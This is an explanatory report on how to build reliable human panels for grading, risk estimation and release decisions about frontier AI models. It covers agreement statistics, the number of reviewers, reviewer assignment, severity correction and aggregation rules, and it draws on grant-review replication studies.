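# Designing reliable human panels for judging frontier AI models: reviewer assignment, discussion and scoring

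## What panels judge, and how agreement among them is measured

A panel is a group of people who each judge the same case. An organiser then combines their judgments into one result. Developers, outside testers and governments use panels to judge frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This work consists of three jobs.

Panels most often grade AI outputs. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about code repositories, three human experts scored answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. Other panels estimate risks. For example, security specialists might each estimate the probability that a new model will enable an amateur to carry out a serious cyberattack within a year. Panels also advise on whether to release a model, or make that decision themselves. Five advisers might read the test results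 for a finished model and recommend that the developer deploy it, delay it, restrict who can use it or add safeguards.

Mistakes in grading can cause mistakes in the other two jobs, because deployment decisions and safety certifications often rest on benchmark scores, as Caban (2026) argues in *Measurement Without Validity*. The jobs differ in how soon anyone can check the result. A programmer can run the code in an answer and see whether it works. A forecast about the coming year takes a year to check, and a developer that withholds a model never learns what would have happened if it had been released.

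### The steps of a panel's work

Most panels follow roughly the same sequence. An organiser chooses the members and assigns cases. Before the meeting, an assigned reviewer studies a case in full and records a preliminary score, working alone and without any contact with other members' views. The other members may know the case only from the discussion. At the meeting, a lead reviewer, usually the assigned reviewer with the closest expertise, presents the case, and the members discuss it and score it again. An aggregation rule, such as a mean, a median, a majority vote or a veto, then turns the individual scores into one result. Panels that grade outputs in bulk often skip the meeting and average the independent scores.

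Three choices open to the organiser may change the result: who judges which case and in what depth (assignment), whether and how members learn one another's views (discussion), and which rule combines the scores (aggregation). Much of the evidence on these choices comes from grant and conference review, where organisers have kept scores for years.

The four Norwegian research funders studied in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) all match applications to reviewers' expertise, but their methods vary. Some use a coordinator to make the match, and others use an algorithm. Some have a primary reviewer read applications in depth, and some send applications to hand-picked outside experts. None assigns reviewers at random, so experts and ordinary panel members may have received different kinds of application, which complicates any comparison between the two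 groups.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different people's scores separate the same cases in the same way. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases to which two reviewers give the same score. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, call it "flawed in nearly all important respects". Agreement gets harder as the number of categories grows, so percentages from different scales are not comparable. Zero percent also doesn't correspond to chance agreement, because two people who toss coins to label answers safe or unsafe will still match about half the time.

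Reviewers agree by chance far more often when most cases belong in one category, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) notes is common in safety evaluation. The table below shows this effect with invented scores. Two reviewers label 100 answers from a model, first in a set where most answers look harmless and then in an evenly mixed set.

| | Mostly safe set | Evenly mixed set |
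|---|---:|---:|
| Both reviewers say "safe" | 80 | 40 |
| Only the first says "unsafe" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second says "unsafe" | 10 | 10 |
| Both say "unsafe" | 0 | 40 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.11 | 0.60 |

In the mostly safe set, the two reviewers flag ten answers each and never flag the same one. Two people who each flagged ten answers at random would be expected to agree slightly more often, on 82% of answers. Both would say "safe" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and "unsafe" on 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

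Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The statistician Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960, and McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, gives the formula:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This comes to (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or −0.11, for the mostly safe set and (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60, for the mixed set. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

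Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives a short formula for two reviewers, two labels and no missing scores: alpha = 1 − (total scores − 1) × (disputed cases) / (product of the two label counts). The mostly safe set has 20 disputed cases and 200 scores, of which 180 are "safe" and 20 "unsafe", so alpha is 1 − (199 × 20) / (180 × 20), again −0.11. In Krippendorff's example, two observers agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095.

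Kappa and alpha agree to two decimals in the table, but they can differ when one reviewer is stricter than the other. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each reviewer's own flagging rate, while alpha pools both reviewers' scores. If all 20 disputed flags in the mixed set had come from the second reviewer, that reviewer would be plainly harsher than the first. Kappa would still rise slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62, while alpha would stay at 0.60. Hayes and Krippendorff object to kappa for this reason.

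Alpha also suits more kinds of panel than Cohen's kappa, which needs the same two reviewers on every case. It allows any number of reviewers and missing scores, and it can give less weight to small differences between scores than to large ones. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale. Alpha was 0.76 when the calculation accounted for the order of the steps and 0.48 when it treated them as unrelated labels, because most disagreements were by only one step. A panel that grades harm from 1 to 5 therefore has to report which version of alpha it used.

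Some statisticians regard very low kappa values as an artefact when most ratings fall in one category. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, describe the "kappa paradox", in which raters agree on nearly every case but kappa is low because one category is rare. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from texts, contains an example. Ratings of the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. With only 28 items and nearly all ratings in one category, a few different ratings could have changed kappa a lot.

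One proposed remedy is Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and stays closer to the raw percentage. On the mostly safe set above, it gives a fairly high 0.76 even though the two reviewers never flagged the same answer. AC1 therefore seems poorly suited to a panel meant to find dangerous outputs. A low kappa or alpha on lopsided data means that the scores contain little evidence that the reviewers can tell cases apart. They may still be able to, and a test set with more unsafe answers would show whether they can. Until then, it is sensible to report raw agreement beside the corrected figure, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* does, and to give agreement on "safe" and on "unsafe" separately.

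### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates this with six invented measurements of how far a spine bends. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43. On a real panel nobody knows the true values, so statisticians estimate both variances from how scores vary between cases and between reviewers.

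Koo and Li count ten forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which can give different results on the same data. One of the most important distinctions for a reader is whether the figure describes a single reviewer or the average of several. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) had people rate AI models' interpretations of what speakers had said, and reports a single-rater ICC between 0.49 and 0.55, while the averaged ratings reached an acceptable level. Averaged ratings are generally more reliable than individual ones, so a paper that gives only the averaged figure can hide wide disagreement among panel members.

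The other distinction is between consistency and absolute agreement. If one reviewer always scores a point below another, their scores are perfectly consistent, since both put the answers in the same order, but they do not agree absolutely. Consistency is enough for ranking five models, but the panel needs absolute agreement when a rule holds back any model that scores above 4 for harm, because a one-point difference can decide the outcome.

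A low ICC can come from poor reviewers, but Koo and Li note that it can also come from cases that hardly differ. Reviewers who grade answers from three excellent models may get a low ICC because the answers differ little in quality, and the same reviewers might get a high one on a mix of strong and weak answers.

### Thresholds

Most researchers interpret alpha using the cut-offs in Krippendorff's textbook, which Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) summarise in *K-Alpha Calculator*: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, values from 0.667 up to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is unreliable. AI researchers also use these cut-offs. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) used them to sort 46 models into reliable, tentative and unreliable. The usual threshold for the ICC is 0.75, which grant reviewers almost never reach, according to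 Hesselberg and colleagues.

These numbers are conventions. Koo and Li call an ICC just above 0.75 "good" and say that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* cites an older scale on which the same value is "excellent". Caban proposes requiring a higher alpha when the stakes are higher: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide deployment. This principle is sensible, but the specific values are not derived mathematically.

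An estimate from a small sample may also land above or below a threshold by chance. The newspaper ratings had an alpha of 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. Hayes and Krippendorff put the probability that the true value was below 0.70 at about 1%, and the probability that it was below 0.80 at about 95%. The same data would therefore pass Caban's threshold for safety scoring and very probably fail the threshold for deployment. Of the 55 papers on AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic, so readers can't compare their agreement with any such threshold. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so the share across the whole field may differ.

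### Agreement and accuracy

High agreement shows that reviewers would give similar scores again, not that the scores are right. McHugh conflates the two when she takes 80% agreement to mean that 80% of the data are correct. Reviewers who make the same mistake also agree, as when three generalists all give top marks to polished code with a security hole that none of them noticed.

Krippendorff distinguishes stability, replicability and accuracy in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-analysis program. Stability means that one person gives the same score on a second occasion. Replicability means that different people, working independently from the same instructions, give the same scores. Accuracy means that the scores match a trusted standard. Accuracy is the strongest of the three, but trusted standards are rare, so most researchers measure replicability and hope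 that replicable scores are also accurate.

Independent judgment matters a great deal because, as Krippendorff warns, agreement becomes deceptively high when coders discuss how to interpret their instructions or settle doubts by consensus. If panel members converge during a meeting, their agreement partly reflects the discussion. Scores given before the meeting give a fairer picture of how far individuals agree. To test whether the whole procedure is repeatable, including the discussion, a second panel has to judge the same cases separately.

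Disagreement can also show organisers which criteria to re-examine and which to leave alone. *DeepRepoQA* reports that its three experts reached an alpha of at least 0.82 on correctness, completeness, relevance and reasoning, but only 0.32 on clarity. A panel of AI judges also did worst on clarity, at 0.41, so the problem does not seem specific to these experts. The raters may have had no shared idea of what clarity meant, or the answers may have hardly differed in clarity.

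The same experts' ratings show how hard it is to interpret one reviewer's dissent. Two of the experts ranked the answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92. The third expert's correlations with them were 0.67 and 0.68. The paper attributes this to a personal rating style, which may be right, but a reviewer who saw a real flaw that the others missed would produce the same pattern. Telling these explanations apart requires examining the disputed answers or using an outside check.

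Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement reflects legitimate differences of expertise, and that very high agreement may mean reviewers are too alike to catch one another's oversights. But they also limit how much disagreement is acceptable. A thermometer is still useful if readings taken moments apart differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C, however good the reason for the variation.

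### Three kinds of noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word noise for unwanted variability in judgments. They divide it into three kinds, which Hesselberg and colleagues apply to reviewers and which also apply easily to people who rate a model's answers.

Level noise occurs because some reviewers are harsher or milder than others overall. For example, one reviewer gives a 3 to nearly every answer that colleagues give a 4. Pattern noise occurs because reviewers differ in which cases they judge more harshly. A reviewer trained in chemistry marks down small slips in answers about laboratory work but lets larger ones pass in answers about law, while a lawyer does the reverse. Occasion noise is variation in the same reviewer's scores from one time to another. A reviewer who gives an answer a 4 in the morning would have given it a 3 in the afternoon, after reading a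 run of excellent answers.

An organiser can correct level noise by adjusting for each reviewer's average, provided that the reviewers saw comparable cases. Pattern noise depends on which reviewers read which cases, so the organiser has to address it when assigning them. Occasion noise is the hardest to detect, because most panels collect only one independent score per reviewer per case, and those scores can't distinguish it from pattern noise. To separate the two, an organiser has to have the same reviewers score some answers again without knowing that they are repeats.

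## Statistical theory: how many reviewers, which assignment, which average

Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces level, pattern and occasion noise because their errors partly cancel out. The size of the reduction depends on how many reviewers there are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

Suppose that each score is the true value of the case plus an error, and that different reviewers' errors are unrelated. Let T be the variance of the true values across cases and E the variance of one reviewer's errors. The reliability of a single reviewer is then:

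r = T / (T + E)

If k reviewers score each case and the organiser averages their scores, the true values stay the same but the variance of the errors falls to E/k. The reliability of the average is:

r_k = T / (T + E/k) = kT / (kT + E)

Dividing the top and bottom by T + E gives the formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Experts rating model outputs have shown a single-rater reliability of 0.27. At that level, three raters give 0.81 / 1.54, or about 0.53. Eight raters fall just short of the usual threshold of 0.75, and nine reach 0.77. Returns diminish quickly, since going from one rater to three adds 0.26, while going from nine to eleven adds only about 0.03. A reliability of 0.90 would take 25 raters. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate similar numbers for grant review, where the four funders they studied would need roughly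 8 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

Even a reliability of 0.75 leaves a lot to chance when a panel selects only the best cases. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) simulated a conference at which three reviewers scored each paper and half the variance in each reviewer's score was specific to that reviewer. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such scores has a reliability of 0.75. With an acceptance rate of 23%, a second set of reviewers would have accepted only a little over 60% of the papers the first set accepted.

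The formula also assumes that the added reviewers are as good as the first. An organiser who can find three specialists in a narrow field may not find nine, so the last few reviewers may add less than the formula predicts.

### Errors that reviewers share

The more serious assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose that each of n ratings has error variance s² and that any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum consists of n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

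variance of the mean = s² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses an equivalent expression for panels of AI judges. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change. The panel is therefore only as precise as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reviewers, a number that cannot exceed 1/ρ. The table gives this effective number for several panel sizes.

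| Panel size | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, no panel can be more precise than about 3.3 independent reviewers, and five reviewers already provide more than two-thirds of that precision. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bound on their precision can be surprisingly low.

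A high ICC does not rule this problem out, because the ICC counts any variation that reviewers share as a real difference between cases. Suppose that single scores have a variance of 100, of which 27 is common to all reviewers, so the ICC is 0.27. Suppose also that only 18 of those 27 units reflect the quality of the answers, and the other nine come from a shared preference for long answers, regardless of quality. As the panel grows, its reliability approaches 1, but the correlation between its average score and true quality never exceeds 0.82, the square root of 18/27. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Gender, Status, and Openness to Being Wrong*, cite a general version of this limit from Robin Hogarth's 1978 work. The limit is the average correlation of members' judgments with the truth, divided by the square root of the average correlation between members' judgments.

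To measure shared errors, an organiser needs cases with trusted answers. Researchers have recently used such cases to measure shared errors in panels of AI judges, which are cheap to run in large numbers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Li and colleagues found that 32 AI judges were worth only about two independent judges on similar tasks.

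People may do better, but the evidence is limited. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were worth four to six independent ones. This estimate comes from sampling at random from a pool of 100 people's answers, so it leaves out any habits that individual annotators carried from one item to the next. It also treats the answer chosen by most of that pool as correct, which hides any mistake the majority shared.

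Members of a human panel can share errors without ever speaking to one another. Secret ballots stop one vote from influencing another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that votes still correlate when voters have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods. Three consequences for AI panels seem fairly clear:

- Reviewers with the same training may all overlook the same kind of hazard. Five machine-learning engineers might all miss a biological risk that a virologist would notice.
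- Reviewers with the same employer may share incentives and assumptions, such as confidence in a safeguard that their company built.
- Reviewers who read the same briefing are all exposed to its omissions. If it leaves out a failed test, recording preliminary scores alone will not help. Some members need access to the raw results or the chance to run tests of their own.

Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest using discipline as a rough guide to which experts will make similar errors. They cite a study of economic forecasts in which averages across different schools of thought were consistently more accurate than averages across economists with more similar backgrounds. But different employers or disciplines do not guarantee independence. In Kohli's panel, the two judges in each of the three pairs with the most similar errors came from different developers.

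Shared errors also affect how an organiser should test whether one model is better than another. If ten reviewers each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, analysed votes from ten AI judges with two tests, one that treated every vote as independent and one that treated each pair as a single observation. In up to 28% of their simulated comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference.

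### Assignment as a measurement design

In a crossed design, every reviewer scores every case. In a nested design, each case has its own reviewers, who score no other cases. In an overlapping design, each reviewer scores only some of the cases, but their sets share enough cases to connect the reviewers.

A nested design can't show whether a low score comes from a strict reviewer or a bad answer. If only Ana scores answer A and gives it 2 out of 5, and only Ben scores answer B and gives it 4, then A may be worse or Ana may be stricter. The invented scores below come from an overlapping design in which each of three reviewers reads two of three answers.

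| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Raw average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer A | 2 | 4 | – | 3 |
| Answer B | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Answer C | 2 | – | 4 | 3 |

B's raw average is one point higher than A's and C's. But Ana scored two points below Ben on A and two points below Chloe on C, while Ben and Chloe agreed on B. The simplest explanation is that Ana is two points harsher than the other reviewers and the three answers are equally good. If Ana and Ben had instead both given A a 2, and every other score had been a 4, the simplest explanation would have been that A was a weak answer. Real scores are noisier than this, so an organiser needs many shared cases to estimate severity with any confidence.

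Scoring 300 answers three times each takes 900 scores under any of the designs. A crossed design has three people read all 300 answers, while an overlapping design could give 30 reviewers 30 answers each. The crossed design is better for ranking, because a harsh reviewer lowers every answer's score by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged, but it makes all the results depend on three people's blind spots.

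The overlap between reviewers' assignments has to connect the whole panel. If one group scores only chemistry answers and another scores only cybersecurity answers, nobody can tell whether lower chemistry scores reflect worse answers or stricter reviewers. Having all the reviewers score a few common cases helps separate the two, although a chemist may be more or less strict on those cases than on chemistry answers. Overlap also shows only how strict reviewers are relative to one another. If every reviewer scores a point too high, the organiser will find out only from cases with a trusted score. This matters when a model's release depends on a fixed threshold.

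### Correcting for severity and error rates

When reviewers have not seen comparable cases, adjusting for each one's average is not enough, but an organiser can use the overlap to estimate case quality and reviewer severity together. Organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have calibrated scores since at least 2005. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, divided each score into three parts:

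score = quality of the paper + offset of the reviewer + the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper

The estimated variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for offsets and 1.27 for particular opinions, so severity was a minor problem. With three randomly assigned reviewers per paper, these figures imply a reliability of 0.72 for the raw average and 0.75 after a perfect severity correction. Adding a fourth reviewer without correction would give 0.77. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate an even smaller gain in grant review, where removing all differences in leniency would cut disagreement by about 1.5%. Severity correction is easy and worth doing when a panel's reviewers differ a lot in severity, but it does not reduce pattern noise, which had more than five times the variance of severity at NeurIPS (though the particular-opinion term also includes occasion noise).

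When a reviewer has scored few cases, the correction for their harshness or leniency should be smaller than their average deviation. Most NeurIPS reviewers had four papers. Suppose one of them scored their papers an average of one point below true quality. With the variances above, the best estimate of that reviewer's harshness is only 0.43 points, because the rest could easily come from disliking a few particular papers. If the average gap were the same over 40 papers, the estimate would be 0.88 points. The earlier NeurIPS methods and the one that Cortes and Lawrence used all limit the estimated offsets in some similar way.

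Many-facet Rasch models, which testing organisations use for essays and oral exams, apply the same idea to rating scales. They replace raw points with the log-odds of receiving one score rather than the score below it:

log-odds = quality of the case − severity of the reviewer − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of that step on the scale

For example, without the last two terms, an answer with a quality of 1 gets the higher of two adjacent scores 73% of the time from a reviewer with a severity of 0, and 38% of the time from one with a severity of 1.5. This method doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. It can also show which reviewers score erratically, such as someone who is strict about chemistry and lenient about law. It still needs a connected design, and it assumes that each reviewer is about equally severe on every case.

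For labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", the usual counterpart is a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It estimates how often each reviewer makes each kind of error, even when nobody knows the correct labels. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with a provisional label for each case, usually the majority vote.
2. Compare each reviewer's labels with the provisional ones to estimate that reviewer's error rates.
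3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each case, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

The outcome can differ a lot from a majority vote. Suppose that 10% of answers are unsafe. One careful reviewer flags 90% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones, while two weaker reviewers each flag 50% of unsafe answers and 30% of safe ones. If only the careful reviewer flags an answer, the majority label is "safe", but the answer has about a 50% chance of being unsafe.

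Dawid-Skene estimation assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the true label. If most reviewers make the same mistake, the method can treat that mistake as the true label and lower its accuracy estimates for the reviewers who were right. Kohli's results, which come from AI judges with strongly correlated errors, fit this explanation. On one set of questions, Dawid-Skene labels were 70.7% accurate, against 72.0% for a simple majority. On another they were slightly better, at 89.5% against 88.7%. Even weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires known answers, improved on the simple majority in the first set by only 0.2 points, to 72.2%. Dawid-Skene may help more on a human panel whose members differ widely in skill and make mostly independent errors.

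### Expertise matching and random assignment

Experts can notice problems that other reviewers can't, so matching reviewers to cases by expertise is an obvious choice. But matching also has statistical drawbacks, because specialists from one field may share errors and the panel tends to split into groups that never score the same cases.

Which effect is larger depends on the reviewers' error variances and correlations. Suppose that specialists' errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, while the errors of reviewers from mixed fields have a variance of 1.5 and a correlation of only 0.1. A single specialist is then better than a single reviewer from the mixed group. For panels of three, however, the error variance of the mean is 0.67 for the specialists and 0.60 for the mixed group. If the mixed reviewers' error variance were 3, the specialist panel would be much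 better, with an error variance of 0.67 against 1.20.

AI judges show the same trade-off. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier models from different developers, which averaged 92% accuracy on a set of answer comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A mixed group of 11 stronger and weaker judges was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was right less often than the frontier models' (91.5% versus 93.3%). On a second set, about safety, the frontier models were less accurate than on the first, and the mixed group's majority was right more often than theirs (71.3% versus 68.0%). The effective number of judges therefore measures how much independent information a panel has, but the panel's accuracy still has to be checked separately.

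Li and colleagues started with panels of the five and seven most accurate AI judges and replaced at most two judges in each to look for better panels. The best swaps replaced strong but redundant judges with ones that ranked much lower individually, and raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. This suggests that an organiser can often replace one of several similar experts with someone from another field while losing little or no accuracy.

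There is less direct evidence about people. Hesselberg and colleagues found that, after adjusting for depth of review, specialist reviewers disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, although they had expected specialists to agree more. In-depth reviews had about 6% less disagreement. The specialists may have noticed more debatable points or received harder applications.

A reasonable compromise is to decide who is competent to judge a type of case and then assign reviewers at random within that group. Random assignment stops a coordinator from choosing sympathetic reviewers and keeps the strictest reviewers from always getting the same kind of case. A coordinator could also reserve one place on each panel for the reviewer whose expertise best fits the case and another for someone from a different field, and fill the rest at random.

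### Mean, median, majority and veto

Suppose five reviewers score a model's potential for harm as 2, 3, 4, 7 and 10 out of 10. The developer will hold the model back if the overall score is 5 or more. The decision depends on how the scores are combined.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2 | Hold back |
| Median | 4 | Release |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest scores | 4.7 | Release |
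| Majority of reviewers at 5 or more | 2 of 5 | Release |
| Veto by any reviewer at 5 or more | 2 vetoes | Hold back |

When errors follow a bell curve, the mean is more precise than the median or a trimmed mean because it uses all the information in the scores. In a large panel, the median would need about 57% more reviewers to be equally precise. But mistakes and manipulation can distort the mean. On a panel of five, one member who changes a score from 1 to 10 raises it by 1.8 points. The median limits any one member's influence, and a trimmed mean is a compromise between the two. With an odd number of reviewers and the same threshold, the median and a majority vote always give the same decision, because the median reaches the threshold exactly when more than half the scores do.

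The 10 may be careless, or it may come from the only reviewer who found a dangerous flaw. No formula can distinguish these cases from the scores alone, so a panel that uses the median or a trimmed mean should have someone read the reasons for extreme scores before setting them aside.

### A release decision with five reviewers

Suppose five independent reviewers each wrongly flag a safe model 10% of the time and miss a dangerous one 30% of the time. The binomial distribution then gives the panel's error rates under each possible rule, so we can compare majority with veto.

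| Flags needed to hold the model back | Safe model held back | Dangerous model released |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (single-member veto) | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 (majority) | 0.9% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 47% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 0.001% | 83% |

With a single-member veto, the panel releases a dangerous model only if all five reviewers miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But all five must also clear a safe model before it is released, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the panel holds back the other 41% of safe models. Majority voting holds back only 0.9% of safe models but releases 16% of dangerous ones.

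The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. If one model in ten is dangerous, majority voting has a lower expected loss than requiring two flags as long as releasing a dangerous model is less than about five times as bad as holding back a safe one. Requiring two flags is best between about five and 104 times as bad, and a single-member veto is best above that. On these figures, a catastrophic risk could easily justify a veto, but a veto holds back more safe models as the panel grows. With ten reviewers instead of five, it would hold back 65% of them. One way to reduce this problem is to have a single flag trigger further testing instead of blocking the release.

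Correlated errors make the rules more alike. When reviewers share mistakes, the other four are less likely to correct one member's error, so the majority rule's false alarm and miss rates tend to rise towards those of a single reviewer, 10% and 30%. The veto produces fewer false alarms, because the wrong flags tend to fall on the same safe models. But it loses much of its protection against dangerous models, because its very low miss rate depended on five separate chances to notice the problem. If all five reviewers rely on the same incomplete test report, they may have only one chance between them. If all five always vote the same way, every rule has the error rates of one reviewer.

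### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. His theorem applies to a choice between two options, one of which is correct, and makes two main assumptions:

- Each member has the same probability of being right, and this is greater than one half.
- Whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with each larger odd number of members and approaches certainty.

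A release panel can easily violate the first assumption on the cases that matter most. Reviewers may be right about most models but usually wrong about a model with a well-hidden danger. If each reviewer misses such a danger 60% of the time, a majority of five misses it 68% of the time, and expanding the panel to 15 raises that to 79%. If any one of five independent reviewers could veto the release, the panel would still catch the danger 92% of the time. This is a strong argument for giving minorities some power over hard-to-detect hazards.

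Adding reviewers of lower ability can also make a panel worse. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the colleagues can outvote the expert. Kohli saw this with AI judges on one set of questions, where the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the majority vote of nine was right 77.7% of the time. To rely on the best judge alone, the organiser has to know in advance who that is, which requires a record of past accuracy.

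Independence is even harder to achieve. Philosophers have tried to rescue it by assuming only that votes are independent given the facts that influence everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this creates a dilemma, because those facts must include all the shared evidence for the votes to be independent, but some of that evidence will be misleading, and misleading evidence makes members more likely to be wrong than right.

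*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that as a jury with shared evidence grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If a developer's test results would mislead even a competent reader about one dangerous model in ten, a very large panel that relies on them will still be wrong about that one. Once a panel is that large, better tests improve its judgments more than additional reviewers do.

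The best rule for combining votes also depends on how widely judges share errors. None of the fixed rules Hossain and colleagues tried was best both when most judges made the same mistakes and when mistakes were concentrated in a small group. They recommend first choosing a rule on a small set of cases with trusted answers. When they did this on eight sets of factual questions, they ended up with a simple majority every time. Release panels have few past cases with known answers, but an organiser could test the rules on models in which developers had planted a hazard.

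## Studies of agreement: the same case judged by several reviewers and several panels

The formulas in the last section use agreement among a panel's members to predict how repeatable the panel's result will be. That prediction is too high if members influence one another or share mistakes. A more direct test is to give the same cases to a second panel. In an early test of this kind, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon sent 150 proposals that had been submitted to the US National Science Foundation to new reviewers. They concluded in 1981 that winning a grant depended to a significant extent on which reviewers happened to read the proposal.

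Later studies of grant and conference review repeated the whole procedure, including the discussion. Nobody knows the correct score in these settings, so the studies mostly test repeatability rather than accuracy.

### Four panels on the same grant applications

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, set up four panels that copied the grant review procedure of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They recruited 42 scientists who had reviewed for the NIH. Three panels, of 10, 12 and 12 members, met in a hotel near Chicago, and a fourth, of eight, met by video. The cases were 25 real applications for cancer research funding. The NIH had funded 16 of them on first submission and the other nine only after rejection and revision. For those nine, the panels read the rejected versions.

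Three assigned reviewers on each panel independently scored each application the panel received, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). Not every panel received every application. Each panel then discussed only the half of its applications with the best preliminary scores, for about 15 minutes each. The assigned reviewers announced their scores and summarised their critiques before the other members joined the discussion. Everyone then gave a final score, and the other members normally stayed within the assigned reviewers' range. In a survey afterwards, 78% of those who answered said the meeting was very similar or identical to a real one.

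The table shows Krippendorff's alpha at each stage.

| | Within a panel | Between panels |
|---|---:|---:|
| Assigned reviewers' preliminary scores | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers' final scores | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| All members' final scores | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Before discussion, agreement is higher between panels than between single reviewers because the panel figure compares averages of three scores. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts this increase, since a single-reviewer reliability of 0.09 gives 0.23 for the average of three. After discussion, the formula fails because the members' final scores are no longer independent. An agreement of 0.67 among ten independent members would imply a reliability of 0.95 for their average, but the panels' final scores agreed no better than chance. Agreement within a panel was therefore almost useless for predicting what another panel would decide.

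One application, which the researchers called "Amsel", shows how this happened. The assigned reviewers on three panels gave it fairly close preliminary averages of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3. After discussion, the panels' final averages were 5.0, 2.6 and 2.1.

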